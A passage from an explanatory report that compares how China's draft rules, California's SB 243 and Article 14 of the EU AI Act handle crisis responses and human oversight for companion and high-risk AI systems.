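The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covers services that imitate human personality and communication and that interact emotionally with users. Regulators can change a draft after consultation, so companies need to follow the final wording.

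The draft sets out two levels of response. If a conversation suggests a serious risk to someone's life, health or property, the service must use replies prepared in advance to reassure the user, encourage them to seek help and tell them where to find it. If the user explicitly talks about carrying out suicide or self-harm, a person must take over the conversation, and the provider must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and older users would have to supply these contacts when they register.

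This is a stronger duty than most chatbot companies have accepted voluntarily. But a person takes over only once the user has spoken explicitly of suicide or self-harm, so the duty would do little about harm that builds up gradually.

#### California

SB 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some bots, including those a business uses only for customer service.

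Such a chatbot may not talk to users unless the company has a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will not measure how many people the system missed, or whether anyone who received a referral called the helpline. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, which gives companies a reason to do more than publish a protocol. But the law does not require a person to read or join the conversation.

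#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which include those that sort emergency calls or decide which patients need urgent care. A service that triaged the patient with the swollen calf could therefore fall under it, but an ordinary companion chatbot generally would not.

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, with another year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

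Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They should also bear in mind automation bias, which the article specifically mentions.

These powers work better for some outputs than for others. A hospital can reverse a triage score before a nurse acts on it, but it can't reverse advice that the patient has already heard.

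Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This is possible because a match is a finished result that can wait until they have checked it.
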